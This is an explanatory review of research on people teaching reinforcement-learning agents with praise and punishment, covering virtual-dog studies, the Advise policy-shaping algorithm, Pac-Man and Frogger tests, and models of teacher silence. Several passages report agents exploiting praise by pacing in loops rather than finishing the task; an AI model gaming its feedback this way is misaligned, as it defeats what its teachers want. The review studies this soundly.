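Training lasted ten game days, each ending when the learner reached the goal or had taken ten steps. Participants responded to every step with one of five buttons. In the first study, the learner was a dog that took a random step one time in five. In the second, the dog always took the step it currently estimated to be best, so that people could better see what it had learned. The third study replaced the dog with Alex, a four-year-old with muddy feet who had to reach the bathroom along the wooden floor without crossing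 the white carpet. Harsh scolding and high praise replaced the shocks and biscuits used with the dog.

The researchers used simulated teachers to check that each learner could be taught in ten days, since failure would mean little otherwise. They ran a thousand for each combination of learner and teaching style. A teacher who rewarded the learner highly for entering the house and punished it for going into the garden or back along the path eventually taught all six. A teacher who rewarded every correct step succeeded mainly with the signalling learners.

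The human teachers got every kind of learner to stay on the path, and in the first and third studies Ho and colleagues found no reliable difference between the six algorithms in this respect. They counted a day as a success if the learner entered the house in fewer than seven steps, which on this grid means four or six. In all three studies, people succeeded significantly more often with signalling learners than with maximisers. The maximisers typically walked up the path, received praise, and turned back before reaching the house.

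The teachers watched learners exploit their praise but did not reduce it. In the first study, praise for correct intermediate steps did not differ detectably between signalling learners and maximisers (p = 0.86), and the model-based maximisers, which were best at exploiting praise, received slightly more of it than the model-free ones. In the second, maximisers got more praise than signalling learners for the steps nearest the house. In the third, there was no detectable difference.

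People had less success teaching learners that were better at maximising reward. They did worse with model-based learners, which can replan at once when the feedback changes, than with model-free ones, which have to find each improvement by chance. In the two dog studies, optimistic starting values also made things worse. An optimistic learner gives high values to moves it has not tried, so it tries them all and finds the loops, whereas a neutral one settles for the first routine that earns reward, which is sometimes the right one. The study with the child gave mixed results, with neutral learners behind on the overall estimate but improving faster from day to day.

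The signalling learners' priors also mattered. In the dog studies, people did better with the learner that considered every policy equally likely than with the one that assumed tiles have values. That assumption, though plausible, initially led the learner to infer tentatively that path tiles were good in themselves, and the teacher had to correct the mistake with further feedback.

### How much the loops prove

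Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward and punishment to communicate. Their data more firmly support a narrower claim, that untrained people's feedback suits a learner that judges each action by the responses to it, but not one that adds up responses along a route. It is harder to infer from this what people intend by their feedback.

People who intend their feedback as an incentive also create reward loops. Reinforcement learning researchers have done so by accident, as with the simulated cyclist that rode in circles, and Ho and colleagues say the mistake is common among people who understand the mathematics. Participants may also have expected a dog to get bored or tired. If walking takes effort, steady praise along the path can be a good incentive without causing the dog to pace. The analysis assumes that the learner cares only about feedback, and Ho and colleagues leave learners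 with other wants to future work.

The third set of experiments is their best answer, since participants could see the dog pacing. But they still had to work out why it was pacing, within at most 100 steps, and nobody told them that some of the dogs were maximisers. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, a 2020 paper on how people teach Q-learning agents, remarks that when people and machines work well together, it is often because the people have learned how to deal with the machine. With a month of practice, participants might have learned how to teach these dogs.

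Knox and Stone's trainers did adapt to some extent, since most of those with the most far-sighted robots gave mainly punishment. This is compatible with Ho and colleagues' result, because their analysis of adaptation covers only the feedback for correct steps. Their teachers may have punished retreats harder without lowering their praise for advances, but if they did, it was not enough to get the maximisers into the house.

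Experiment 3 also did not test a maximiser that looks only at the next response. Such a learner, for example TAMER, avoids loops without any theory of teachers. The signalling learner with equal priors is nearly the same, since it too ranks the moves on each tile by the feedback they have received there. Its success is therefore evidence against planning ahead on praise, but only weak evidence for Bayesian inference. The inference is useful when the prior carries some knowledge, but in this small garden the more knowledgeable prior made teaching harder.

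State training is a problem for the signalling learner as well. Suppose an owner praises Fido equally for any step along the path. On the middle tile, he happens to step back first and is praised. Stepping back now has the highest total praise on that tile, so he repeats it, and the total grows each time. On the first tile, he steps forward for the same reason. He ends up pacing between the two tiles, even though he isn't trying to collect praise. People did manage to teach the signalling learners, which suggests that few of them kept up pure state training once the dog was moving under their guidance, or that they praised forward steps more warmly.

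These results come from a task with nine tiles, online participants earning small sums, and learners that everybody knew were virtual. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), by contrast, the learners were people and the teachers could type whatever they liked. Across 104 pairs playing ten games each, teachers tended to start with descriptions that corrected specific behaviour, then moved to evaluation as the learner's score improved. Evaluative messages appeared in 63% of games, descriptions in 34% and direct commands in only 6%. So people readily evaluate even when they are free to explain, but they tend to explain first, which Fido's owners could not do.

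Sarin and Cushman (2023), in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, studied how teachers choose their feedback. They showed 243 people 64 objects that varied in six features, such as colour, shape and pattern, each with two possible values. One object was worth 100 points and the rest were worth 1. The teacher knew each object's worth and had to guide a learner to the 100-point object using only a scale from "very bad" to "very good".

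The learners were programs that behaved identically for three turns. They chose an object with nothing in common with the target, then one with the right shape, then one with the right shape and colour. On the fourth turn, each picked an object with two correct features, but the two features differed between learners. A "base" learner kept the shape, which it had got right twice, and added a new feature. An "incidental" learner dropped the shape, kept the colour, which it had got right once, and added a new feature. A "novel" learner dropped both and found two new ones.

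If teachers had been reporting the object's value or its closeness to the target, they would have given all three learners the same response. On a scale from −2 to +2, the base learner averaged −0.27, the incidental learner −0.93 and the novel learner −1.32. The signalling model also fails to explain these scores, because all three choices were equally wrong. Teachers did not use feedback in the most informative way either, since the novel learner had revealed the most new information and received the lowest scores. Sarin and Cushman think teachers were protecting what they believed they had already established with the learner. They caution that shape and colour always came first and may be easier to notice, and that they have not yet built a formal model. When a teacher tells an agent "bad", the teacher may mean "you have forgotten what we agreed", and the agent cannot tell this from its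 current choice alone.

### Punishment as a message

If feedback is communication, a punishment that does not hurt should work as long as its message is clear. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) tested this in four experiments. People expected harmless but communicative punishments to be as effective as harmful ones, and in some situations they preferred them. They readily looked for the message in a punishment, and they expected someone to learn from it only to the extent that the message was clear. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that punishment works only by hurting. But most of them concern what people *expect* punishment to do, so they are better evidence about teachers than about how learners actually respond.

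Punishment also does things that a message cannot. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Players punished betrayal less when they could tell their partner how they felt after each round, but they still punished a great deal. An agent that reads every punishment as a statement about the right action will therefore mistake some anger for instruction.

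Punishment may be partly a message to onlookers. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* proposes a model in which people deciding whether to punish consider both the direct consequences and what onlookers will conclude about the punisher's values and motives. For example, an owner who scolds Fido loudly while the neighbour is watching may be doing so partly to show the neighbour that she cares about flowerbeds. In that case, the volume is not a reliable measure of how serious Fido's mistake was.

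The strongest challenge to the wider theory concerns its claims about infancy. *The cultural evolution of teaching* links Ho and colleagues' view to natural pedagogy, the theory that infants are born ready to be taught and respond to signals such as eye contact. It judges the evidence for that theory unsound, noting for example that infants do not consistently prefer a direct gaze to an averted one. This weakens the claim that people are born with a special channel for teaching. The garden experiments measured what adults do with a slider, so their results would hold even if the adults had learned the habit at school.

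Even learners who read punishment as a message can draw different lessons from it. *What people learn from punishment* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2025) reports online experiments on people who watch an authority punish somebody. According to MIT's *Learning from punishment*, participants read about a hypothetical society and judged, before and after seeing the punishment, how wrong the act was and how just, selfish and biased the authority was. Their prior beliefs affected how much their judgements changed. The same punishment can lead one observer to conclude that the act was wrong and another that the authority is unfair, and Radkani and colleagues reproduced this split with a model in which everybody reasons sensibly from different prior beliefs. The action-signalling learner cannot reach the second conclusion, because it assumes that the teacher knows the target policy and wants to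 convey it.

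## Feedback as a label on the right action

Ho and colleagues built the action-signalling learner to study teachers, so it learned only from their responses. Most agents that engineers want to train also receive some reward from their surroundings, such as points in a game. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced Advise, an algorithm that learns from feedback and reward together and treats a person's "right" or "wrong" much as the action-signalling learner does. Policy shaping is the paper's name for the general idea of applying feedback directly to the policy.

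Griffith and colleagues object to treating human feedback as reward for a practical reason. An engineer who wants to add "yes, that's right" to a game's score has to decide how many points it is worth, and the sentence gives no basis for choosing. Earlier projects chose the number by trial and error for each task. Griffith and colleagues instead treat the sentence as policy feedback, a claim about which action is right. To use it, the agent needs to know only how often such claims are true, which is the teacher's consistency C.

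### From labels to a policy

If an action is right, a teacher with consistency C labels it "right" with probability C and "wrong" with probability 1 − C. If the action is wrong, the two probabilities change places. One "right" and one "wrong" are therefore equally likely in either case and cancel out. For each action in each state, Advise keeps only the difference Δ between the number of "right" labels and the number of "wrong" ones. If the agent had no opinion beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

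P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Suppose Fido's owner has praised the forward step twice more than she has criticised it. If her C is 0.8, the formula gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. If her C is 0.55, the same surplus of praise gives only 0.60, and Fido needs a surplus of about 14 to be 94% sure. At that C, she gives about 55 correct labels and 45 wrong ones per hundred, so the surplus grows by about one for every ten labels. Fido would need about 140 labels on one action in one state to learn what the better teacher conveys in three or four.

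The formula judges each action separately. Advise normally adds the assumption that the teacher has a single right action in mind for each state, and it then scores each action by

C^Δ(s, a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for the other actions in s)

and rescales the scores to add up to 1. Say Fido is on the middle tile and can go forward, go back or step into the flowers. His owner, whose C is 0.8, has said "right" once to the forward step and "wrong" once to the flowers. The scores are 4 for forward, 1 for back and 0.25 for the flowers, or 76%, 19% and 5%. Stepping back has no labels of its own, but its probability depends on the labels the other two received. Under this assumption, as Griffith and colleagues put it to their reviewers, a yes to one action is a no to the rest, so the agent learns more from each label.

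The scores are proportional to (C / (1 − C))^Δ, so each extra "right" multiplies an action's odds by C / (1 − C). This factor is 4 when C is 0.8, 1.22 when C is 0.55, and 1 when C is 0.5, so at 0.5 the labels have no effect. The running-total learner of Ho and colleagues follows the same rule. With responses of exactly +1 and −1, their setting of β = 2 corresponds to a C of 0.88.

Griffith and colleagues combine the labels with what the agent learns from the environment by pairing Advise with Bayesian Q-learning, a version of Q-learning that stores a range of plausible values for each action instead of a single estimate. The agent repeatedly draws a value for every action from these ranges, and the share of draws in which an action comes out best becomes its probability. Advise multiplies these probabilities by the ones from the labels. Suppose Fido's own experience has misled him and gives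 30% to going forward, 60% to the flowers and 10% to going back. After multiplying by his owner's labels, he goes forward 83% of the time. If her C were 0.55, he would still favour the flowers, at 51%.

Multiplication is the right way to combine two independent sources of evidence if the uncertainty estimate for each is accurate. Bayesian Q-learning's estimates are slightly off because they narrow too early. Griffith and colleagues corrected this with an extra exploration setting, which they tuned by hand to 0.5 for one game and 0.0001 for the other. They present C as the only parameter Advise needs, which is true of the part that handles feedback.

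The labels never enter the action values, so the agent is not drawn to loops of actions that earn more praise than criticism, and the engineer's reward still determines what is valuable in the long run.

Griffith and colleagues assume that the teacher knows the right answer, but that noise between the teacher and the agent flips some labels, each independently of the others. They also assume that each label refers to the action the agent has just taken, and leave delayed feedback to future work.

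### Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two arcade games. In Pac-Man, the player had to eat two food pellets on a five-by-five grid while one ghost moved around. In Frogger, it had to cross a four-by-four grid with two cars and two water hazards. In both games, the player gained 500 points for winning, lost 500 for losing, and lost 1 for every step. A simulated teacher labeled actions using a person's list of the best actions in every state. Where two actions were equally good, the researchers took 10 points off one of them so that only one was best.

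Griffith and colleagues compared their method with three from Knox and Stone (2010), *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, which had tried eight ways to combine a person's feedback with an ordinary reward in search of the best one. All three store feedback as a number, positive for "right" and negative for "wrong", and use an influence weight that rises with each label and fades otherwise.

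- Reward shaping multiplies the number by the weight and adds the result to the game's reward, so it changes the values the agent learns.
- Action biasing adds the same weighted number to the estimated value of an action only at the moment of choosing, and leaves the stored estimates alone.
- Control sharing sometimes hands the decision over. With a probability equal to the influence weight, up to a maximum of 1, the agent takes the action with the best feedback, and otherwise it follows its own policy.

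In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) used feedback models from human trainers to retest the four most successful methods for combining human feedback with reward. The tasks were a simulated car between two hills and a cart that balances a pole. Action biasing and control sharing did best on both tasks, while reward shaping made no significant difference on the pole task even at its best setting. Methods did better the more they acted on the choice of action and worse the more they interfered with the learned values. These results were evidence against adding feedback to the reward before Advise existed. Griffith and colleagues went further and asked whether the agent should store feedback as a quantity of reward at all.

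They varied how often the teacher gave feedback and how often it was correct, and tested each combination in 500 runs of 300 games each. The table gives the total reward on a scale where the same learner with no teacher scores 0, so a negative number means the teacher made the learner do worse.

| Game | Simulated teacher | Reward shaping | Action biasing | Control sharing | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
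| Pac-Man | Labels every action, always correct | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Pac-Man | Labels 1 action in 10, always correct | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Pac-Man | Labels half the actions, C = 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.13 |
| Pac-Man | Labels every action, C = 0.55 | −0.47 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.01 |
| Frogger | Labels every action, always correct | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Frogger | Labels 1 action in 10, always correct | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
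| Frogger | Labels half the actions, C = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Frogger | Labels every action, C = 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.02 |

Advise came first in six of the eight comparisons. With a perfect teacher, it led the next best method by 0.19 in Pac-Man and 0.29 in Frogger. With a moderately reliable teacher in Pac-Man, action biasing beat it, 0.25 to 0.13. Griffith and colleagues think that action biasing gives feedback too much influence, and that in this case the extra push towards the goal happened to help.

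The results for C = 0.55 bear most directly on mistaken feedback. In Pac-Man, all three rival methods did worse than a learner without a teacher. Control sharing did worst because a single label raises its influence weight to 1, after which the agent obeyed a teacher who was wrong 45% of the time. Advise scored −0.01, so the labels neither helped nor hurt it.

Reward shaping also produced the circling seen in agents that maximise praise. When labels were rare or unreliable, the Frogger agent could loop endlessly unless a "right" label was worth only one point, so the researchers had to use that value. Pac-Man moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost came close enough to drive it away.

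### Why Advise lost nothing

In every condition, the experimenters gave the teacher's true C to Advise but not to the other methods, even when C was 0.55 and the labels were nearly worthless. The other methods kept the settings that had worked best with a perfect teacher. Griffith and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that knowing C would not have helped anyone set the other methods' parameters, because those parameters correspond only loosely to C.

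Their own follow-up weakens that answer. They reran action biasing with "right" worth 0, 500 or 1,000 points. In Pac-Man, 1,000 points did better than learning alone when C was 0.8, and far worse when C was 0.55. At 0.55 the best value was 0, which means ignoring the teacher. An engineer who knew the teacher was barely better than a coin toss could have chosen 0 and matched Advise. The gap of 0.32 between the two methods in that condition therefore comes mostly from not knowing how reliable the teacher was.

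Advise adds a rule for turning a known reliability C into a weight. On a logarithmic scale, each net label raises an action's score by ln(C / (1 − C)), which is 1.39 at C = 0.8 and 0.20 at C = 0.55. Action biasing also adds a fixed amount per label, but to an estimate measured in game points, so the right amount depends on the game's scoring and size. When the researchers enlarged Frogger to a six-by-six grid with four cars and 33,360 states, and kept every setting the same, the three rival methods performed about as well as an agent with no teacher. Their influence weights faded on a schedule suited to the small game. Advise still learned faster than the agent with no teacher. The rival methods could have been retuned for the larger game, but people who train robots can rarely run the training enough times to find good settings.

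Since nobody knows a real person's C exactly, the researchers also tested Advise with wrong values. The teacher labelled half of the actions with a true C of 0.8, and Advise assumed 0.55, 0.8 or 1.0. Assuming 0.55 lost nearly all the benefit, as expected. Assuming 1.0 slightly sped up learning, because with this many labels the correct ones soon outnumber the mistakes and the agent benefits from trusting them sooner. Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can leave the agent with a worse policy, especially when feedback is very rare, because the agent treats a single wrong label as nearly certain and may never receive another to correct it.

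That test was easy, since the teacher was fairly good and every assumed value was above 0.5. Later work used worse teachers. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) fixed the assumed C at 0.8 for simulated teachers of varying quality, and found that a wrong value severely damaged performance. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) also assumed 0.8, in a small Pac-Man game where the true values were 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The agent did best when the assumption was correct and poorly otherwise. A teacher with a C of 0.2 is wrong four times in five, so an agent that assumes 0.8 grows more certain of wrong actions as labels accumulate. In both papers, having the agent estimate C as it learned recovered most of the lost performance. Advise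 therefore has little protection against a teacher's mistakes unless its value for C is roughly right.

### Are labels really different from values?

In the paper's reviews, which the machine-learning conference NIPS has published, one reviewer raised a sharper objection. Subtracting the "wrong" labels from the "right" ones, the reviewer argued, already converts them into a value, whatever Griffith and colleagues claim. Griffith and colleagues replied that Δ is a number that stands for evidence about an action, not a reward, and that it never mixes with the values inside the learning algorithm. They conceded to another reviewer that action biasing is the method closest to theirs in principle.

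Later surveys also disagree about how to classify Advise. Zhang and colleagues list it among the techniques that use feedback as reward. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), an earlier survey, describes it as treating feedback as direct policy labels, and Bahrpeyma classes it as guidance that acts on the policy.

How the agent uses numerical feedback affects its behaviour more than whether the feedback is numerical. If the number enters the reward, the agent can plan to collect more of it, which makes loops attractive. Loops don't become attractive if the number only influences the choice of action in the state where the person gave it, as in both action biasing and Advise. Griffith and colleagues showed something narrower than their title suggests, because many of the benefits come from keeping feedback out of the learned values, which Knox and Stone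 had already done. Advise adds a principled way to weight the feedback.

A second reviewer asked about teachers who are inconsistent on purpose. Someone who wants a rat to pull a chain first rewards it for going near the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Suppose the trainer has labelled touching "right" six times and then gives no more labels until the rat pulls the chain. At C = 0.8, the six labels favour touching by 4,096 to 1 over an action with no labels, and the trainer's silence doesn't reduce that ratio. Griffith and colleagues replied that the labels are meant to guide exploration, and that the policy learned from the environment's reward should take over once the feedback subsides. For that to happen, the agent's own experience would have to favour pulling over touching by more than 4,096 to 1. An agent like Fido, with no reward except his owner's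 responses, would have no such policy.

Repeated errors cause just as much trouble. If an owner who loves roses wrongly criticises the same good step three times, an agent that assumes C = 0.8 becomes 98% sure that the step is bad. The formula treats the three labels as independent evidence, although they are one opinion given three times.

### Twenty-six human teachers

Advise had learned only from programs until Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tried it with 26 volunteers from a university campus. The volunteers played Pac-Man for five minutes and then watched recordings of games the experimenters had played. Pac-Man paused briefly after each move so that the viewer could press one key for "correct action" or another for "bad action", which removed most of the problem of delayed responses. Everyone judged the same moves, so their labels could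 be compared.

The researchers then gave the labels, unchanged, to a Q-learning agent that played 1,000 games. The agent used the simpler formula, which allows several right actions in a state, with an assumed C of 0.7 for every teacher. Q-learning always solves these boards eventually, so the researchers measured the average score during learning, which rises when the labels speed up learning. They also generated labels from a simulated teacher that approved moves matching a policy known to win.

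| Source of the labels | First test board | Second test board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, told that silence would count as approval | 447 | 371 |
| People, told that silence would count as criticism | 459 | 410 |

Cederborg and colleagues had expected people's labels to be useful but worse than the simulated teacher's. Human labels improved the score twice as much as the simulated teacher's did on the first board, and more than three times as much on the second. The simulated teacher marked every way of winning but one as bad, while people approved of several good routes. Its mistakes came from the convenient assumption that each state has a single right action, which the original tests had relied on. A simulated teacher with a C of 1 agrees perfectly with one particular policy, but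 it can still be a poor judge of the game.

People gave no response to about 30% of the moves, so the team also studied silence. After the first round, the team told half the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. The volunteers then judged the same recordings again, reversed left to right so that they wouldn't recognise them. Telling people that silence meant approval lowered the value of their labels to about the level of the simulated teacher's, while telling them it meant criticism made almost no difference. A likely reason is that the first group stopped confirming good moves because they expected silence to count as approval, so the agent lost those labels.

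In a separate analysis, the researchers counted every silence as "correct" for people who had been told nothing about silence. This improved learning, and the gain on the second board was statistically significant. Counting silence as approval was the better choice even for volunteers told to use it as criticism.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that people who say nothing are usually content. The researchers also labelled every move in the recordings "good", without consulting any teacher, and this worked significantly better than labelling every move "bad". The moves came from people who were playing to win, and a random player nearly always dies, so labelling every recorded move "good" trains the agent to copy competent players. Part of the benefit of reading silence as approval must come from this. If the recordings had shown an unskilled agent early in its training, the same rule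 would have labelled its mistakes as good.

The experiment also didn't give the same human labels to an agent that treats them as reward, so it shows that people's labels help Advise but not whether another interpretation would make better use of them. Cederborg and colleagues offer an argument rather than a comparison. If only the final outcome matters, a teacher who gives reward must make every route to the same outcome add up to the same total. An action that creates a problem would then need a penalty larger than all the praise for the good moves that later fix it. Few people could work this out while watching a game. If the actions themselves are the goal, as in teaching a dance, treating feedback as a label is right almost by definition.

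The other limit is that the volunteers judged fixed recordings and never saw the agent learn, so they could not praise a move less or change their standards as it improved. Both habits appeared in the experiments with virtual dogs, and they are hard to handle for an agent that adds up labels over a whole training session.

### Training the agent live

Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, had 24 people train a policy-shaping agent in person, in a game where it had to rescue an injured man from a radiation leak. Participants could criticise or praise the agent in their own words. Software transcribed the speech, and a second program, designed to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, labelled each remark positive or negative. The same people also trained an agent that took spoken directions such as "left" and "down".

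The two agents received a similar number of instructions, but the policy-shaping agent earned less reward, took more steps and needed more training time. People found it more frustrating, less intelligent and harder to understand. One possible reason is that an agent using Advise can repeat an action just after being told it is wrong. If the agent has four possible actions and no preference among them, one "wrong" reduces the chance of repeating the action from 25% to about 8% at C = 0.8, and only to 21% at C = 0.55. The agent is using the label correctly, but a person who sees it repeat the action may well conclude that it is ignoring them. "Wrong" also doesn't identify which of the other three actions is right, whereas an instruction such as "left" does.

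This comparison shows that an algorithm can use every label in a statistically sound way and still be unpleasant to teach. Tests with a simulated teacher could not have shown this. Because the comparison is with direct instructions, it gives no reason to go back to treating remarks as reward.

### When no state comes up twice

Counting labels works only if the agent returns to the same state. A robot arm whose joints can take any angle will almost never be in the same position twice, so nearly every Δ stays at zero. In *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021) replaced the counts with a neural network that estimates from the state the probability y that each action is right. Labels on one position then affect the estimates for similar positions.

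The network has to know that some labels are wrong, and C enters through the training rule. After a "right" label, the probability the network gave to that label is

y × C + (1 − y) × (1 − C)

and training adjusts the network to make the labels it has seen more probable. Suppose it is almost certain that an action is right and the teacher says "wrong". Ordinary training would penalise it heavily, since it treats the label as the truth. With C set to 0.8, the network expects to hear "wrong" about a good action one time in five, so the penalty can never exceed −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. One contradictory label therefore moves the network only so far. As in Advise, the agent multiplies the network's probabilities by those of its own policy, though here the influence of the feedback fades over time in case the network has learned the teacher's errors.

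Wei and colleagues tested this method, deep policy shaping, on a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target with its tip. The teacher was a previously trained agent, and the researchers reversed some of its labels at random. They compared the method with the same learner without feedback and with DQN-TAMER, which combines that learner with TAMER's predictions of human feedback. They averaged the results over 100 random choices of settings because people who train robots can seldom repeat the training to tune them.

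With perfect labels, deep policy shaping did 16% better than the learner alone and 11% better than DQN-TAMER. With 75% correct labels, its lead over the learner alone shrank to about 4%, which was not statistically significant. With 60% correct labels, it did slightly but not significantly worse than the learner alone, while DQN-TAMER did significantly worse, by 6%. Deep policy shaping again received the true C, while DQN-TAMER received no information about the teacher's reliability.

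A longer version, *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, also compares the methods when each used the best of ten settings. When 75% of the feedback was correct, deep policy shaping beat DQN-TAMER by 14%. At 60%, DQN-TAMER did slightly better, and it was the only one of the two that significantly beat the learner without feedback. These results resemble those in Pac-Man. When the teacher is unreliable, treating feedback as a label on the right action mainly helps an engineer who can't tune the agent, since a well-tuned alternative can do as well.

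Erskine and colleagues applied the approach to a more practical task, controlling insulin doses for virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. They used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for preclinical trials of some treatments. Four simulated teachers, with consistencies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, labelled a sample of the agent's decisions. Over the whole of training, the agent without labels kept blood glucose in the healthy range 37% of the time for a child, 46% for an adolescent and 61% for an adult. With labels on randomly chosen decisions, the figures rose to 50%, 70% and 80%. With labels on its least certain decisions, they reached 54%, 76% and 89%.

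The agent made those gains with a crowd of teachers, one of whom was usually wrong, and it learned on its own which teachers to trust. These gains are the best evidence so far that policy labels can help on a difficult task. But the teachers were noisy copies of an agent that had already learned the task, and the experiment did not test the same labels as reward.

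## Modelling the teacher's habits, silence and mistakes

Advise, the algorithm that counts "right" and "wrong" labels, models a teacher with a single parameter, the consistency C, which someone has to supply. It learns nothing from the teacher's silence. But people differ in when they respond as well as in how often they are right, and an agent that works with one person for a while may learn what that person's signals mean.

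*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, by Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, starts with how to interpret a teacher's silence. It presents two algorithms, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), which needs the teacher's habits specified beforehand, and I-SABL, which infers them. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, by Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), gives the full derivation and more experiments.

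### Silence as evidence

SABL's teacher model has two steps. After each action, the teacher judges whether it matches the behaviour she wants, and she misjudges it with probability ε. Then she decides whether to respond. If she thinks the action was right, she stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise praises it. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punishes it. That gives the probability of each response:

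| Response | If the action is right | If the action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ |

Suppose Fido's owner misjudges one step in ten, and stays silent after 10% of the steps she thinks are right and 80% of those she thinks are wrong. After a right step, the probability of silence is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17. After a wrong one, it is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.73. Silence is therefore about 4.3 times as likely after a wrong step as after a right one, so Fido should treat it as fairly strong evidence that the step was wrong.

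SABL applies Bayes' rule after every action, including those that get no response. Suppose Fido is on the middle tile and thinks it equally likely that his owner wants him to go forward, go back or step into the flowers. He tries the flowers and she says nothing. He multiplies the probability of the flowers by 0.17 and the other two by 0.73, then rescales, which leaves 10% for the flowers and 45% for each of the others. Next time he steps back, and again she says nothing. The probability that she wants him to go forward is now 68%, although he has never tried it. If he then goes forward and she praises him, he is 95% sure that forward is right.

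The learner has to be right about the teacher's habits. If Fido had swapped the two silence rates, believing that his owner mostly scolds, her first silence would have made him 68% sure she wanted him in the flowers.

If the two silence rates are equal, silence is as likely after a right action as after a wrong one, so SABL ignores it and is very close to Advise. Praise multiplies the odds of an action by (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 for Fido's owner and matches Advise's factor with C = 1 − ε. Unlike Advise, SABL counts only the last signal the teacher gives after an action, so a teacher who presses the wrong key can correct the mistake by pressing the other one.

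### Inferring the habits

I-SABL does not know the silence rates, and its difficulty is circular. To learn what silence means, it needs to know which actions were right, and silence is part of the evidence about which actions were right. It gets round this with expectation maximisation, a standard method for estimating two unknowns that depend on each other:

1. It starts from a randomly chosen policy as its guess at what the teacher wants.
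2. For every pair of silence rates between 0 and 1, it works out how probable the whole history of feedback would be if the guess were correct. It uses these probabilities to weight the pairs.
3. It picks a new policy, choosing in each state the action with the highest value of α × (praises − punishments) + β × silences.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the policy stops changing.

Apart from a scaling factor they share, α is ln((1 − ε)/ε), the same weight that Advise gives a label, and β is the weighted average of ln(P(silence | right action)/P(silence | wrong action)) over all pairs of silence rates. If I-SABL had inferred the habits of Fido's owner exactly, α would be 2.20 and β would be −1.46, so one silence would count against an action about two thirds as much as a scolding.

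The method works because the teacher's feedback is clearer in some states than in others. Suppose the owner has praised Fido nine times out of ten for going in from the door tile, and has said nothing four of the five times he stepped back from it. Her praise shows that going in is right on that tile, and its frequency shows that she seldom lets a good step pass without comment. Fido can then treat her silence on the middle tile as evidence that a step was wrong, even though she may never have responded there. If she had never responded anywhere, he could not tell what her silence meant, because the same silences would fit both a teacher who mostly praises and a teacher who mostly scolds and wants something different.

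### How people responded

To find out whether people have such habits, Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers to train a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a field. A rat appeared every two seconds from one of 12 places around the edge, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The trainer could press a key to reward or punish it, or do nothing. Trainers ended the session when they thought the dog had learned the task or never would. The researchers counted a trainer as responding to right actions if he or she responded to them more than half the time, and applied the same rule to wrong actions. They later gave a similar task to paid online workers.

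| Trainers | Sessions | Usually respond to both | Mostly praise | Mostly punish | Rarely respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, some from dog-training forums | 227 | 93 | 125 | 6 | 3 |
| Paid workers | 519 | 446 | 59 | 4 | 10 |

More than half of the volunteers' sessions, but only 11% of the paid workers', used mostly praise, which made silence informative. Reward-only training is common with real dogs, and in the first volunteer study people with more dog-training experience were significantly more likely to use it. The paid sessions are probably the better guide to people in general, though the researchers excluded those in which the dog got fewer than half of the places right, and the workers earned a bonus if it got 90% right. Whether the screen showed a dog, a robot, a snake or a plain arrow made no significant difference to how people taught.

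In the first volunteer study, trainers kept the same strategy in both halves of 85% of sessions. The most common change was from mostly praising to responding to both correct and incorrect actions, which happened in 10 of the 64 sessions that began with mostly praise. One participant described rewarding every correct response at first, then only some of them at random once the dog had improved. With that trainer, a learner could take silence as disapproval early in the session but could infer little from it later. I-SABL assumes one pair of rates for the whole session, so it would average the two periods.

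### How the algorithms did

The researchers compared SABL and I-SABL with two algorithms that score praise as +1 and punishment as −1, then choose the action with the highest average score so far. One ignores silence, as TAMER did in some experiments, and the other scores it as 0, as Cobot did. A score of 0 is hard to interpret. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues ask whether the agent should repeat the action, because 0 is better than −1, or try another, which might earn +1.

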